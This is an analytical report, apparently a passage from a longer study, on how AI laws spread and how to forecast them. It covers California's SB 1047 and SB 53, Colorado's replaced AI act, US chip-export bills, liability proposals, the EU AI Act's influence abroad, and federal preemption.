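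The best clue was a failed bill from earlier in the same two-year legislature, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, which would have required a yearly report from a third-party auditor. Its audit section and the one in SB 315 impose similar duties but share no string of five words. A person reading both bills, or a language model comparing them provision by provision, would have seen the similarity immediately, but a program looking for copied text would have missed it. Kim's finding that most reuse in AI bills happens within a state also suggests looking first at a state's own earlier bills.

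An audit duty in a failed bill is weak evidence of what will pass, since sponsors often propose more than they can enact. The synopsis of SB 3312 didn't mention audits, and a forecaster reading SB 315 could have had at most ten days' notice before the Senate vote.

DLA Piper's observation about stricter versions would not have been enough to predict the next state's law. A forecaster who assumed in January 2026 that the next state would take the tougher option each time would have been right about deadlines, penalties and whistleblowers, but would have missed audits because neither existing law included them. There was also little reason to make that assumption then, since New York's lawmakers had just introduced a rewrite that brought their act closer to California's but left out the whistleblower rules.

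### Three decisions or one?

The spread may be weak evidence about other states. All three states are large and had Democrats in full control, and their officials knew what the others were doing. Davis Wright Tremaine says the core obligations "appear to be intentionally harmonized", and Dunne (2026), a commentator at George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, writes that the laws look deliberately coordinated. If the three states in effect made one joint decision, counting them as three separate adoptions overstates the evidence.

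The evidence for coordination is strongest for the wording of the bills. It is weaker for the decisions to adopt them, since New York's legislators voted before California's. Illinois also departed from the common text on the provision that matters most to companies, which would be odd if the aim was a uniform standard. The votes of Illinois Republicans and the Republican bill in Michigan suggest that the idea can appeal beyond one party.

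The forecast depends on the interpretation. The table applies the adoption rate from the nine months after California's law to the remaining states, using party control before the November 2026 elections.

| Interpretation | Rate among the states that could have followed | Expected adoptions in a similar period |
|---|---|---|
| Any state may follow California | 2 of 49, or 4% | 1.9, in any of 47 states |
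| Only Democratic-controlled states follow | 2 of 15, or 13% | 1.7, among 13 states |
| As above, but New York acted independently | 1 of 14, or 7% | 0.9, among 13 states |
| Three large states coordinated once | No usable rate | Close to 0 |

The first two rows predict almost the same number of new laws, but in very different places. We can't yet tell which is more accurate, because no state under Republican or divided control has adopted such a law and few legislatures have met since July. Adoption by a Republican-controlled state in 2027 would be strong evidence for the first row. Adoption by another large Democratic-controlled state would be consistent with every row except the last. By then, legislators will also be able to learn from California's experience with SB 53. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on the law's first year, expect California's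 choices in carrying it out to affect AI governance elsewhere.

Disclosure laws may spread more slowly than breach-notification laws did, partly because other states already get much of the benefit of California's law. When ChoicePoint first notified only Californians that criminals had their data, legislators elsewhere had an obvious grievance. But anyone in any state can read a safety framework that a developer publishes because of California's law, as DLA Piper points out. Developers send incident reports confidentially to the states that require them, however, so a legislature that wants its own officials to receive those reports still has a reason to pass a law.

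## Rules on computing power and liability

The threshold of 10^26 operations in the three frontier-developer laws also appeared in SB 1047, a broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would also have set rules for companies that rent out computing power and penalties for developers whose models cause harm. Comparing it with California's bill from the following year shows which terms lawmakers kept and which they dropped.

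Rules on computing power do one of three things:

- A compute threshold decides which companies a law covers. It doesn't limit anyone's computing.
- A training or customer duty requires developers or cloud providers to act when a training run is large enough, for example by reporting it or checking who is paying for it.
- A chip or cloud control limits who may buy advanced chips or rent time on them.

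Liability rules also differ in who can use them:

- A right to sue lets injured people take a company to court under the new law.
- A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions. In the bills discussed here, the state attorney general enforces it.
- A defense protects a company from lawsuits or penalties if it has met certain conditions, such as following a recognized safety standard.

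SB 1047 combined a compute threshold, duties on cloud providers and a duty of care. It gave the public no new right to sue.

### SB 1047 from introduction to veto

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists 12 dated versions, the last from September.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) analyzes the March version of the bill. That version required a developer, before training a model above the threshold, to determine whether it could reasonably rule out "hazardous capabilities", such as helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties. The developer had to certify its answer under penalty of perjury. The attorney general could seek up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

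Wiener chose 10^26 operations because the largest models of the time had probably used about 10^25, and tests on them had found warning signs. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold for reports to the federal government. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the number would be obsolete within a year and that small models could be more dangerous than large ones.

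By June a model also had to use more than $100 million of computing to fall under the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The bill now required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm and, starting in 2028, to obtain a certificate from an outside auditor.

The largest concessions came in August. Calvin explains them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in injury lawsuits. They also removed the penalty of perjury and a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The attorney general could seek civil penalties from developers only for violations that caused harm or an imminent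 threat to public safety. Wiener said the changes addressed "core concerns from industry leaders", according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), made some terms stricter. It moved the start of outside audits up to 2026 and based penalties on the cost of computing alone. The maximum was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for a later one, or $10 million and $30 million for a model with $100 million of computing.

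The final text also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, ask what the computing was for, and be able to shut the work down. These requirements applied to clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

| Date in 2024 | Vote | Yes–no | Share of votes against |
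|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 | 0% |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32–1 | 3% |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 | 10% |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 | 21% |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48–16 | 25% |
| 29 August | Senate, on the Assembly's changes | 30–9 | 23% |

The number of senators voting no rose from one to nine in three months, although the main enforcement terms had become weaker. The spatial model of voting would predict fewer no votes. The earlier audit date may explain part of the rise, but the bill had also become far better known over the summer, and industry groups were still opposing it. A model that uses only a bill's text and legislators' past votes can't take publicity or industry opposition into account.

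Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. In August, the bill passed the Senate with enough votes to override a veto, but was six short in the Assembly. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, and the legislature did not override the veto.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the threshold. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was operating in a high-risk setting. He did not object to the duty of care or the penalties, and called for "severe consequences for bad actors".

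### Which terms came back

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, kept the computing-power threshold and dropped the liability terms. A forecaster who took the veto message literally would have expected the opposite.

| Term | Changes to SB 1047 during 2024 | In SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | Kept, with a $100 million cost test added | Kept, without the cost test |
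| Whistleblower protection | Narrowed for contractors | Kept, without contractors |
| Incident reports | Kept at 72 hours | Kept, usually within 15 days |
| Civil penalties | Only after harm or an imminent threat | At most $1 million |
| Duty of care | Weakened twice | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Added for 2028, then moved to 2026 | Dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down | Kept | Dropped |
| Checks on cloud customers | Kept | Dropped |

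The 2024 amendments to SB 1047 were a better guide to SB 53 than the veto message was. Wiener had already weakened the duty of care and the penalties in 2024, and SB 53 dropped the duty and cut the penalties. The 10^26 threshold was in the March, June and final texts of SB 1047, and SB 53 kept it. But a forecaster relying on the amendments would have been wrong about three terms. The shutdown requirement and the customer checks barely changed in 2024, and the audit requirement became stricter, yet SB 53 has none of them.

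The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists amendments made to the bill "to address opposition concerns". They removed audits planned for 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue at which the heavier duties apply from $100 million to $500 million. The compute threshold stayed. It probably placed little burden on the industry, since a high threshold exempts most companies, whereas a duty of care exposes the rest to lawsuits.

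Newsom's criticism of the threshold may still have had some effect. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 2027. The California Legislature would have to pass a bill to change the number of operations, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency change it by regulation. A future change in the threshold should therefore leave drafts and votes for forecasters to study. SB 53's enacted text also counts the computing that a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run.

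Comparing California's 2024 and 2025 bills on frontier AI shows that legislators kept the disclosure terms and dropped most of the terms that could have stopped a release or led to a large court award. A count of introduced bills would record one bill each year, which would suggest steady interest in the subject but miss the change in content.

The comparison of SB 1047 and SB 53 is limited to one state, one sponsor and one governor. A term that legislators drop in one state can also succeed in another, as audit requirements did in Illinois in 2026.

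A program that traced copied text only through state bills would probably misidentify SB 1047 as the source of the 10^26 threshold, which appeared earlier in Biden's executive order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the number remains in three state laws.

### Votes and rules on chips

Congress has voted on controlling access to chips, but seldom on a chip bill alone. The clearest recorded vote is on H.R. 2683, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, with 39 members not voting (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*).

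The bill concerned a gap in export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports of sensitive technology, did not treat cloud computing as an export (Crowell & Moring, 2026), so a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could rent time on one in another country. The bill would let the bureau control remote access that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

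Predicting a yes vote from every member would have been right for 94% of the votes cast on HR 2683. *HR 2683 Passes in House* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reports that all 22 votes against came from Republicans, so party narrows down who might vote no but doesn't identify them. The House debated the bill for less than 14 minutes under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. Leaders normally reserve it for bills they expect to pass easily.

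The vote was also a poor predictor of whether the bill would become law. A similar bill passed the House in 2024 but died in the Senate without a vote, according to Caixin Global (2026).

The Commerce Department then acted without a vote in Congress. Since 19 November 2026, a department rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a November 2026 alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule applies to the chips, which the department could already control, while H.R. 2683 would give it power over remote access itself. Because the two measures overlap, a forecaster who followed only the bill could have correctly predicted no new law in 2026 but failed to warn a cloud company that it would soon need licenses.

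Chip provisions can also pass inside a larger bill. The National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, is an attractive place to add them because Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add three measures on exports to China: the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act.

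By mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another version. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. Congressional leaders and committee chairs negotiate the final text. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed. The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months.

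The defense bill is almost certain to pass, so the fate of these provisions depends mainly on whether negotiators keep them in the text. The year before, the Senate's defense bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, but negotiators left it out of the final version. If the 2026 provisions stay in, the final roll call will be a poor measure of members' positions on chips, because a member who opposes the chip limits but wants to fund the military will probably vote for the whole bill.

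Of the three kinds of compute rule, compute thresholds leave the most useful record, because the number appears in every draft and a forecaster can follow it from bill to bill. Bills that set training and customer duties also leave drafts, but the federal reporting duty came from an executive order. Chip and cloud controls have the weakest record, because agencies write most of them and Congress often votes on its own versions as part of other legislation.

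### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's SB 24-205, enacted in 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It gave the systems' developers and the companies using them a duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful bias in such decisions.

Colorado governor Jared Polis signed the law despite reservations. In 2025 senators, including the law's original sponsor, proposed amendments to soften it and give companies more time, but the regular session ended without a vote, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In a special session that August, lawmakers delayed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a legal challenge continued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

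Four days later, senators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records six amendments in four days, a 57–6 House vote and a final 34–1 Senate vote. Polis signed the bill on 14 May, 13 days after its introduction. Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of both laws, called the first "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

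The replacement removed the duty to prevent discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system is involved, explain its role after an unfavorable decision, and give them a chance to correct their data and ask for human review. The attorney general enforces these requirements but, until 2030, must first give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation. The law creates no new right to sue.

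Not every change favored companies. People can still sue under existing discrimination laws, and SB 26-189 sets out how courts should divide fault between a system's developer and the company using it. It also voids contract clauses that make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of these systems, according to Holland & Knight (2026). SB 1047's final text had a similar ban on shifting liability by contract, so the idea has now become law in another state through a different kind of bill.

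A forecast in May 2024 that Colorado would enact a duty of care would have been correct, but the duty never applied to anyone. The best warning of the repeal was the set of amendments that senators proposed a year earlier, in 2025. The largest concession was made between the 2024 act and its replacement, SB 26-189, so a forecaster who compared only versions of the new bill would have missed it. The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a pending challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

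### How often liability terms survive

The available counts can't give a reliable survival rate for liability terms. The best figures are from Gluck and colleagues. In their 2025 group on liability and accountability, 17 bills had passed at least one chamber, and eight of those (47%) had become law or were awaiting a governor's decision. The share was 60% for bills on particular uses of AI and 67% for bills on particular technologies.

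Those percentages cover only bills that had already passed a chamber, and the published text doesn't give the number of liability bills introduced. The successful bills in the three groups add up to 27, but the report counts only 20 in total, so some bills must appear in more than one group.

The label "liability" causes a larger problem, because it covers both rules that increase developers' legal risk and rules that reduce it. The successful bills include a Texas law that sets up a regulatory sandbox, a program in which companies can test products under relaxed rules, and an Arkansas law on who owns the copyright in AI-generated material. A Utah law gives companies a defense if they have taken certain governance measures. Several of the eight successful liability bills reduced developers' legal risk, but a forecaster who saw only the count might conclude that the risk had increased.

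IAPP's own tracker has the same difficulty because it records voluntary and mandatory requirements in the same way. A bill that requires companies to assess their risks therefore looks the same as one that protects them from liability if they choose to do so. IAPP found that many of the 2025 bills offered such protection. Texas, for example, won't prosecute a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and follows a recognized risk-management framework.

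Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion but includes no totals. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, says several states considered proposals that could make developers broadly liable for what users do with their systems. The enacted laws it highlights cover chatbots, digital replicas and audits. CCIA opposes broad liability, so it has a reason to make the proposals sound sweeping. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, also found that legislators had retreated from broader bills, including attempts to hold developers responsible for bias.

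A better count would follow individual provisions. For each bill, a researcher would record whether it contained a right to sue, a duty of care or a defense when it was introduced, then check each later version and any successor bill. SB 1047's duty of care passed the legislature, but the governor vetoed the bill and its successor dropped the duty. Colorado's duty of care became law but was removed before it took effect. Two cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a bill's passage doesn't mean its liability terms will last.

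### Liability proposals in Congress

As of December 2026, federal proposals include all the main approaches to liability, but none of the three bills described here is law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let injured people sue AI developers under federal product-liability rules. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits if they publish technical information about their models. The newer SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

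The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors have circulated but not formally introduced. It has no bill number, committee or votes, so a database of introduced bills would leave it out. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the sponsors introduce the Act in the next Congress, a forecaster can compare the new text with the 2026 draft to see whether they weakened the liability clause before any committee vote.

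## Spread between countries

American state legislatures write in one language, have the same two parties and mostly publish roll calls. National legislatures have much less in common, so text comparison, vote models and diffusion models are harder to apply across countries. Researchers use these methods internationally mainly to study whether other countries are copying the European Union, whose AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose.

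### Two forms of the Brussels effect

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU without coercion. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* attributes it to the appeal of the EU's market of 450 million consumers. In the de facto form, companies apply EU rules everywhere because one version of a product costs less than two. In the de jure form, other governments write EU rules into their own laws.

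Only the de jure form appears in foreign statutes. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) considers a bank in one of four African countries that buys AI from a European vendor. The bank could face the Act's requirements through its contract even though its own parliament never voted on them, and a bill tracker would miss this. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* also distinguishes cases in which EU law itself applies to companies abroad, and these produce no foreign bill to track either.

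A forecaster can't assume de facto spread, in which companies apply one jurisdiction's rules worldwide. Most American online services give European users more privacy protection than American users, so a single global standard isn't always the cheapest choice.

Two years before the EU adopted the AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively forecast that parts of it were likely to have both de facto and de jure Brussels effects. The de jure part of that forecast can now be compared with other countries' laws.

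### Translation, party discipline and private bargaining

Alignment programs look for matching words, but the Korean text of a law shares almost none with the English text of the AI Act. A researcher has to translate one of them first, and the translator's word choices can create or destroy a match. In *Towards Automatic Comparison of Data Privacy Documents*, Kawintiranon and Liu (2021) used BERT, a language model that represents passages as numbers called embeddings, to compare privacy laws modeled on the EU's. BERT did better than the other methods they tried, but they tested it on only a small set of hand-labeled examples. Embeddings can also treat "shall" and "may" as near-synonyms.

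Countries also put their rules in different kinds of documents. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) notes that governments use the term "AI regulation" for both the EU's AI Act and a non-binding British policy. South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves some of its scope to presidential decrees, so a comparison of statutes alone would miss part of the law.

Votes are less informative in most parliamentary systems because members nearly always follow their party. If 300 members belong to five parties and always vote with their party, the roll calls contain only five distinct voting records. A forecaster can predict the result from each party's seat count but can't tell which members would accept a stricter AI rule. Party was also the most useful information in the simulated European Parliament votes described earlier. In Vietnam, where one party controls the National Assembly, votes are even less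 informative.

In the EU, the European Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each adopt a position. Negotiators for the three institutions then settle the final wording in private meetings called trilogues. The opening positions and the final text are public, but the record of what each side conceded is incomplete.

Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023. Under the deal, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. None of the three opening positions contained that threshold. Someone who had read all three could have forecast rules for general-purpose models, but not the threshold for applying the strictest rules.

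### How much treaties copy

Trade agreements are easier to compare because many have an official English text. In *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, Allee and Elsig (2015) studied 211 two-party agreements signed between 1954 and 2009. They used software to compare each agreement with those that already existed (22,351 pairs) and count matching strings of at least five words. They then recorded how much of each agreement also appeared in its closest match.

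The median agreement shared 69% of its text with a single earlier one, and the most common share was between 85% and 89%. Counting only whole matching sentences lowered the average by 10 percentage points. According to the abstract of the published version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019), at least 100 agreements took 80% or more of their text from one source. Negotiators sometimes copied too much, as in a 2008 agreement between Canada and Peru that contains annexes headed "Schedule of Colombia".

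Nearly all the heaviest copying was by countries reusing their own text. For example, Albania's 2003 agreements with Moldova and with Bosnia and Herzegovina are 99% the same. A forecaster could therefore predict much of the wording of Albania's next agreement, but the overlap is weak evidence that a rule will spread to a country that has never used it. Kim found that most reuse in state AI bills was also within the same state.

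Investment treaties follow a related pattern. Alschner and Skougarevskiy (2016), in *Mapping the Universe of International Investment Agreements*, compared more than 2,100 of them and found that developed countries tend to write the rules and developing countries tend to accept them. According to IISD's *Mappinginvestmenttreaties.com* (2016), governments want consistent texts so that a host country has one set of commitments to observe. These findings apply only loosely to AI statutes, because parliaments don't negotiate domestic laws with foreign governments.

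### Data-protection laws

The closest precedent for the AI Act is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973, and 172 countries had one by March 2025 (Greenleaf, *172 countries with data privacy laws*). On average, 3.3 countries a year have adopted one since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020.

Much of the content of data-protection laws comes from Europe. *The European model*, from the French data-protection regulator CNIL, cites Greenleaf's 2012 finding that later laws closely resembled the 1995 EU directive, which the GDPR has since replaced. MLex's *The GDPR resonates globally, perhaps even more outside Europe than in it* quotes Greenleaf's judgment that the GDPR strongly influenced almost all of the 42 countries with new laws since 2017.

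McNicholas and Crum (2024), in *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws*, measured the wording instead. One of their measures, Jaccard distance, is

1 − (strings found in both texts / strings found in either text)

If two laws each contain 100 different short strings and share 40 of them, the distance is 1 − 40/160, or 0.75. Identical texts score 0, and texts that share no strings score 1. McNicholas and Crum also used cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity described earlier. To make the scores easier to interpret, they calculated scores for pairs of rules whose relationship was already known.

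| Pair | Known relationship | Jaccard | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Companies Act 1948, Indian Companies Act 1956 | Copied | 0.541 | 0.147 |
| UK and Singapore corporate governance codes | Influenced | 0.632 | 0.162 |
| UK Statute of Anne 1710, US Copyright Act 1790 | Influenced | 0.768 | 0.420 |
| US and Italian rules on hearsay evidence | Influenced | 0.921 | 0.710 |
| US and German tax rules on charities | Unrelated | 0.926 | 0.795 |
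| Average pair of data-protection laws | – | 0.752 | 0.386 |

The average pair of data-protection laws is about as close in wording as the first US copyright act is to its British model. But text comparison can miss influence. American law influenced the Italian hearsay rule, yet the Jaccard distance between the Italian and American rules is almost the same as that between two unrelated tax rules. A low similarity score between a foreign AI law and the EU's is therefore weak evidence that the EU had no influence.

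The share of similar pairs also depends on the measure. McNicholas and Crum count 14% of pairs as similar using Jaccard distance and 1.4% using cosine distance, with a separate cutoff for each.

They also found that laws grouped by region more often than they copied the EU texts directly. Barbados and Antigua and Barbuda, for example, both let organizations process personal data "to administer justice", a ground missing from Zambia's and Zimbabwe's lists. This is compatible with Greenleaf's counts, since a country can receive European ideas through a neighbor's law. Similarly, most later US state privacy laws followed Virginia's structure, although California had acted first. To predict which country will adopt a law next, a forecaster should therefore compare draft laws with those of nearby countries as well as with the GDPR.

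The four most similar pairs of data-protection laws were only 3.5 years apart on average. McNicholas and Crum conclude that many governments copied earlier laws without waiting to see how they had worked.

Countries that copy a law don't always enforce it. *A regulatory clustering of privacy laws*, from the German research institute bidt, found that Ghana's and Brazil's rules were closest to the GDPR but that both countries ranked at the bottom for enforcement. A model that predicts countries' first privacy laws also has few countries left to cover. Greenleaf, in *Global data privacy laws 2025*, concludes that revisions of existing privacy laws are now more important than new ones.

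### AI laws outside the United States

The AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education. It also requires disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Other countries have adopted the idea of risk levels more readily than the requirements attached to them.

| Law or bill | Categories | Status in December 2026 |
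|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Prohibited, high-risk, disclosure duties, general-purpose models | In force; high-risk duties postponed |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | High-impact, generative, models above a compute threshold | In force since January 2026 |
| Brazil, PL 2338/2023 | Excessive, high and lower risk | Passed by the Senate in 2024, not yet law |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | High, medium and low risk | In force since March 2026 |

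South Korea's list of "high-impact" uses resembles the EU's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025) shows that the list covers job and loan screening, transport, government decisions and the assessment of schoolchildren. But CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, an essay from a transatlantic think tank, notes that Korea requires no third-party inspection before launch and caps fines at 30 million won (about €21,000). The EU's highest fine is 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. A commentator quoted in IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* sees no Brussels effect in the law.

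Korea also has a duty for the largest models, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) shows. The act left the compute threshold to a decree, which set it at 10^26 operations, the same as in the American state laws and ten times the EU's. A single score for how "European" the Korean law is would hide that its list of uses resembles the EU's while its threshold matches the American one.

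Amendments may bring South Korea's AI Basic Act closer to the EU's AI Act. Legislators filed nine of them between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would require developers to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form and service providers to label it visibly. Another would exempt simple photo editing from labeling, and a third would add work assignment and personnel management to the high-impact list. The EU's act has similar provisions on all these points, but the sponsors come from three parties and may simply be solving the same practical problems the EU faced. Forecasters should still watch amendments more than new bills, because the government's AI strategy committee decided in November to revise existing laws first (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

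Of the major pending proposals, Brazil's bill most closely resembles the AI Act, but its timing depends on Brazilian politics. *Brazil’s AI Act*, a comparison by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, warned that October's elections would probably delay the bill to 2027 if it didn't pass by August. The bill was still in the Chamber of Deputies on 5 November (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*). A separate consumer bill with disclosure duties, human review and bias audits advanced in June (Mann, 2026, *Brazil Advances AI Consumer Protection Rules With Real Teeth*).

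Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast was therefore partly right, though "parts of the EU regulatory regime" is so loose that the forecast is hard to prove wrong. Canada's similar bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Almada and Radu argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the Act's origins in EU product-safety law will undermine the EU's ambition to spread its legislative text. A country without the EU's standards and inspection bodies would have to build them before duties copied from the Act could work.

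Published text comparisons can't show how much countries have copied from each other. *Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility* (Nizza, 2025) compares the vocabulary and tone of the EU's AI Act with those of US executive orders. *AI regulation in the EU, the US and China* (Prenga, 2024) counts words in official documents from those three jurisdictions. Both studies measure what the texts emphasize and how they phrase it, but neither traces provisions from one statute to another.

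### A source that changes

In July 2026 the EU postponed its high-risk duties, most of which were due to apply from August. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same amendment added a ban on AI "nudification" apps.

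A diffusion dataset that records the AI Act as one adoption in 2024 would miss both its staggered start dates and the postponement of its high-risk duties. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, so the postponement shouldn't change a forecast that depends on the earlier provisions. It should make other governments less likely to adopt high-risk duties soon, especially if they are waiting for evidence of how those duties work. Countries that copy the Act for prestige may not wait, but they now have to decide whether to copy the original timetable or the delayed one.

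Korea's high-impact rules took effect before the European rules they resemble, so the first evidence of how such rules work may come from Korea. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that six months in, companies were still raising problems with the criteria for "high-impact" AI. Comparisons between countries' texts also need to use the versions that existed at the time. Comparing Brazil's 2024 Senate text with today's AI Act, for example, uses a version that the senators could not have seen.

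### Are American states converging with Europe?

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws are moving American regulation toward something comparable to the EU's AI Act. Its strongest comparison is between the AI Act and a draft federal bill from June 2026 that builds on those state laws. Both define the products and companies they cover, require a safety check before release and require reports of serious incidents. The draft is stricter in one respect, since it requires an independent assessor where the EU relies on the manufacturer's own declaration.

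The comparison is weaker than it looks because it matches a bill about frontier models with the EU's rules for high-risk systems. The state laws are closer to the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose developers must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. The duties are similar, but the EU can fine such a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, while the highest penalty in the three state laws is $3 million.

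Similar duties don't show that the states followed Europe. Large developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and legislators on both continents could have started from those. The states' threshold of 10^26 operations came from President Biden's executive order, which he signed before the EU's negotiators agreed on their own threshold.

Colorado's 2024 law was closer to the core of the AI Act because it regulated "high-risk" systems and included duties to prevent discrimination. Colorado replaced it in May 2026, two months before the EU postponed its own high-risk duties. The two retreats also look like convergence, but complaints about cost and complexity in both places could explain them without either government influencing the other.

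The evidence for convergence justifies reading the AI Act for ideas that might appear in state bills, but not raising or lowering the odds of a state law when the EU adopts or delays a similar rule. A state bill that copied a distinctive EU provision with no American source, such as the 10^25 threshold, would be stronger evidence.

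## Federal preemption and rules made without a vote

The methods described so far assume that next year's rules will be made in much the same way as last year's. Past patterns stop applying when a break in the process changes who makes the rules or how. The main example is federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. If Congress barred states from regulating AI models, the hazard of adoption would drop to zero in every state at once, regardless of what its neighbors or governing party had done.

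The expected number of state adoptions doesn't show the full risk of federal preemption. If 47 states each have a 5% annual hazard of adopting a law, the expected number of adoptions over three years is 6.7. Adding a 20% chance that Congress bars new state laws on the first day lowers that number only to 5.4, but raises the chance of no adoptions from under 0.1% to about 20%.

A federal law that sets a minimum standard, or floor, lets states pass stricter rules, while one that sets a ceiling prevents them from doing so. The few lines of a bill that deal with state law can therefore matter more to a state forecast than the rest of the bill.

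### Attempts at preemption since 2025

The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025 as part of its budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium*. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove it. Supporters then tried to add it to the annual defense bill. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) on 26 November opposed that attempt, which had failed by early December.

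President Trump issued Executive Order 14365 without Congress on 11 December 2025. In it, he told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws and the Commerce Department to list problematic ones. He also threatened to restrict broadband and other grants to states with AI laws (Levy, 2026, *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*). An executive order directs federal agencies and can't cancel a state law by itself. Brianna Titone, a Democratic state representative in Colorado, told News From The States that the order had no teeth for that reason.

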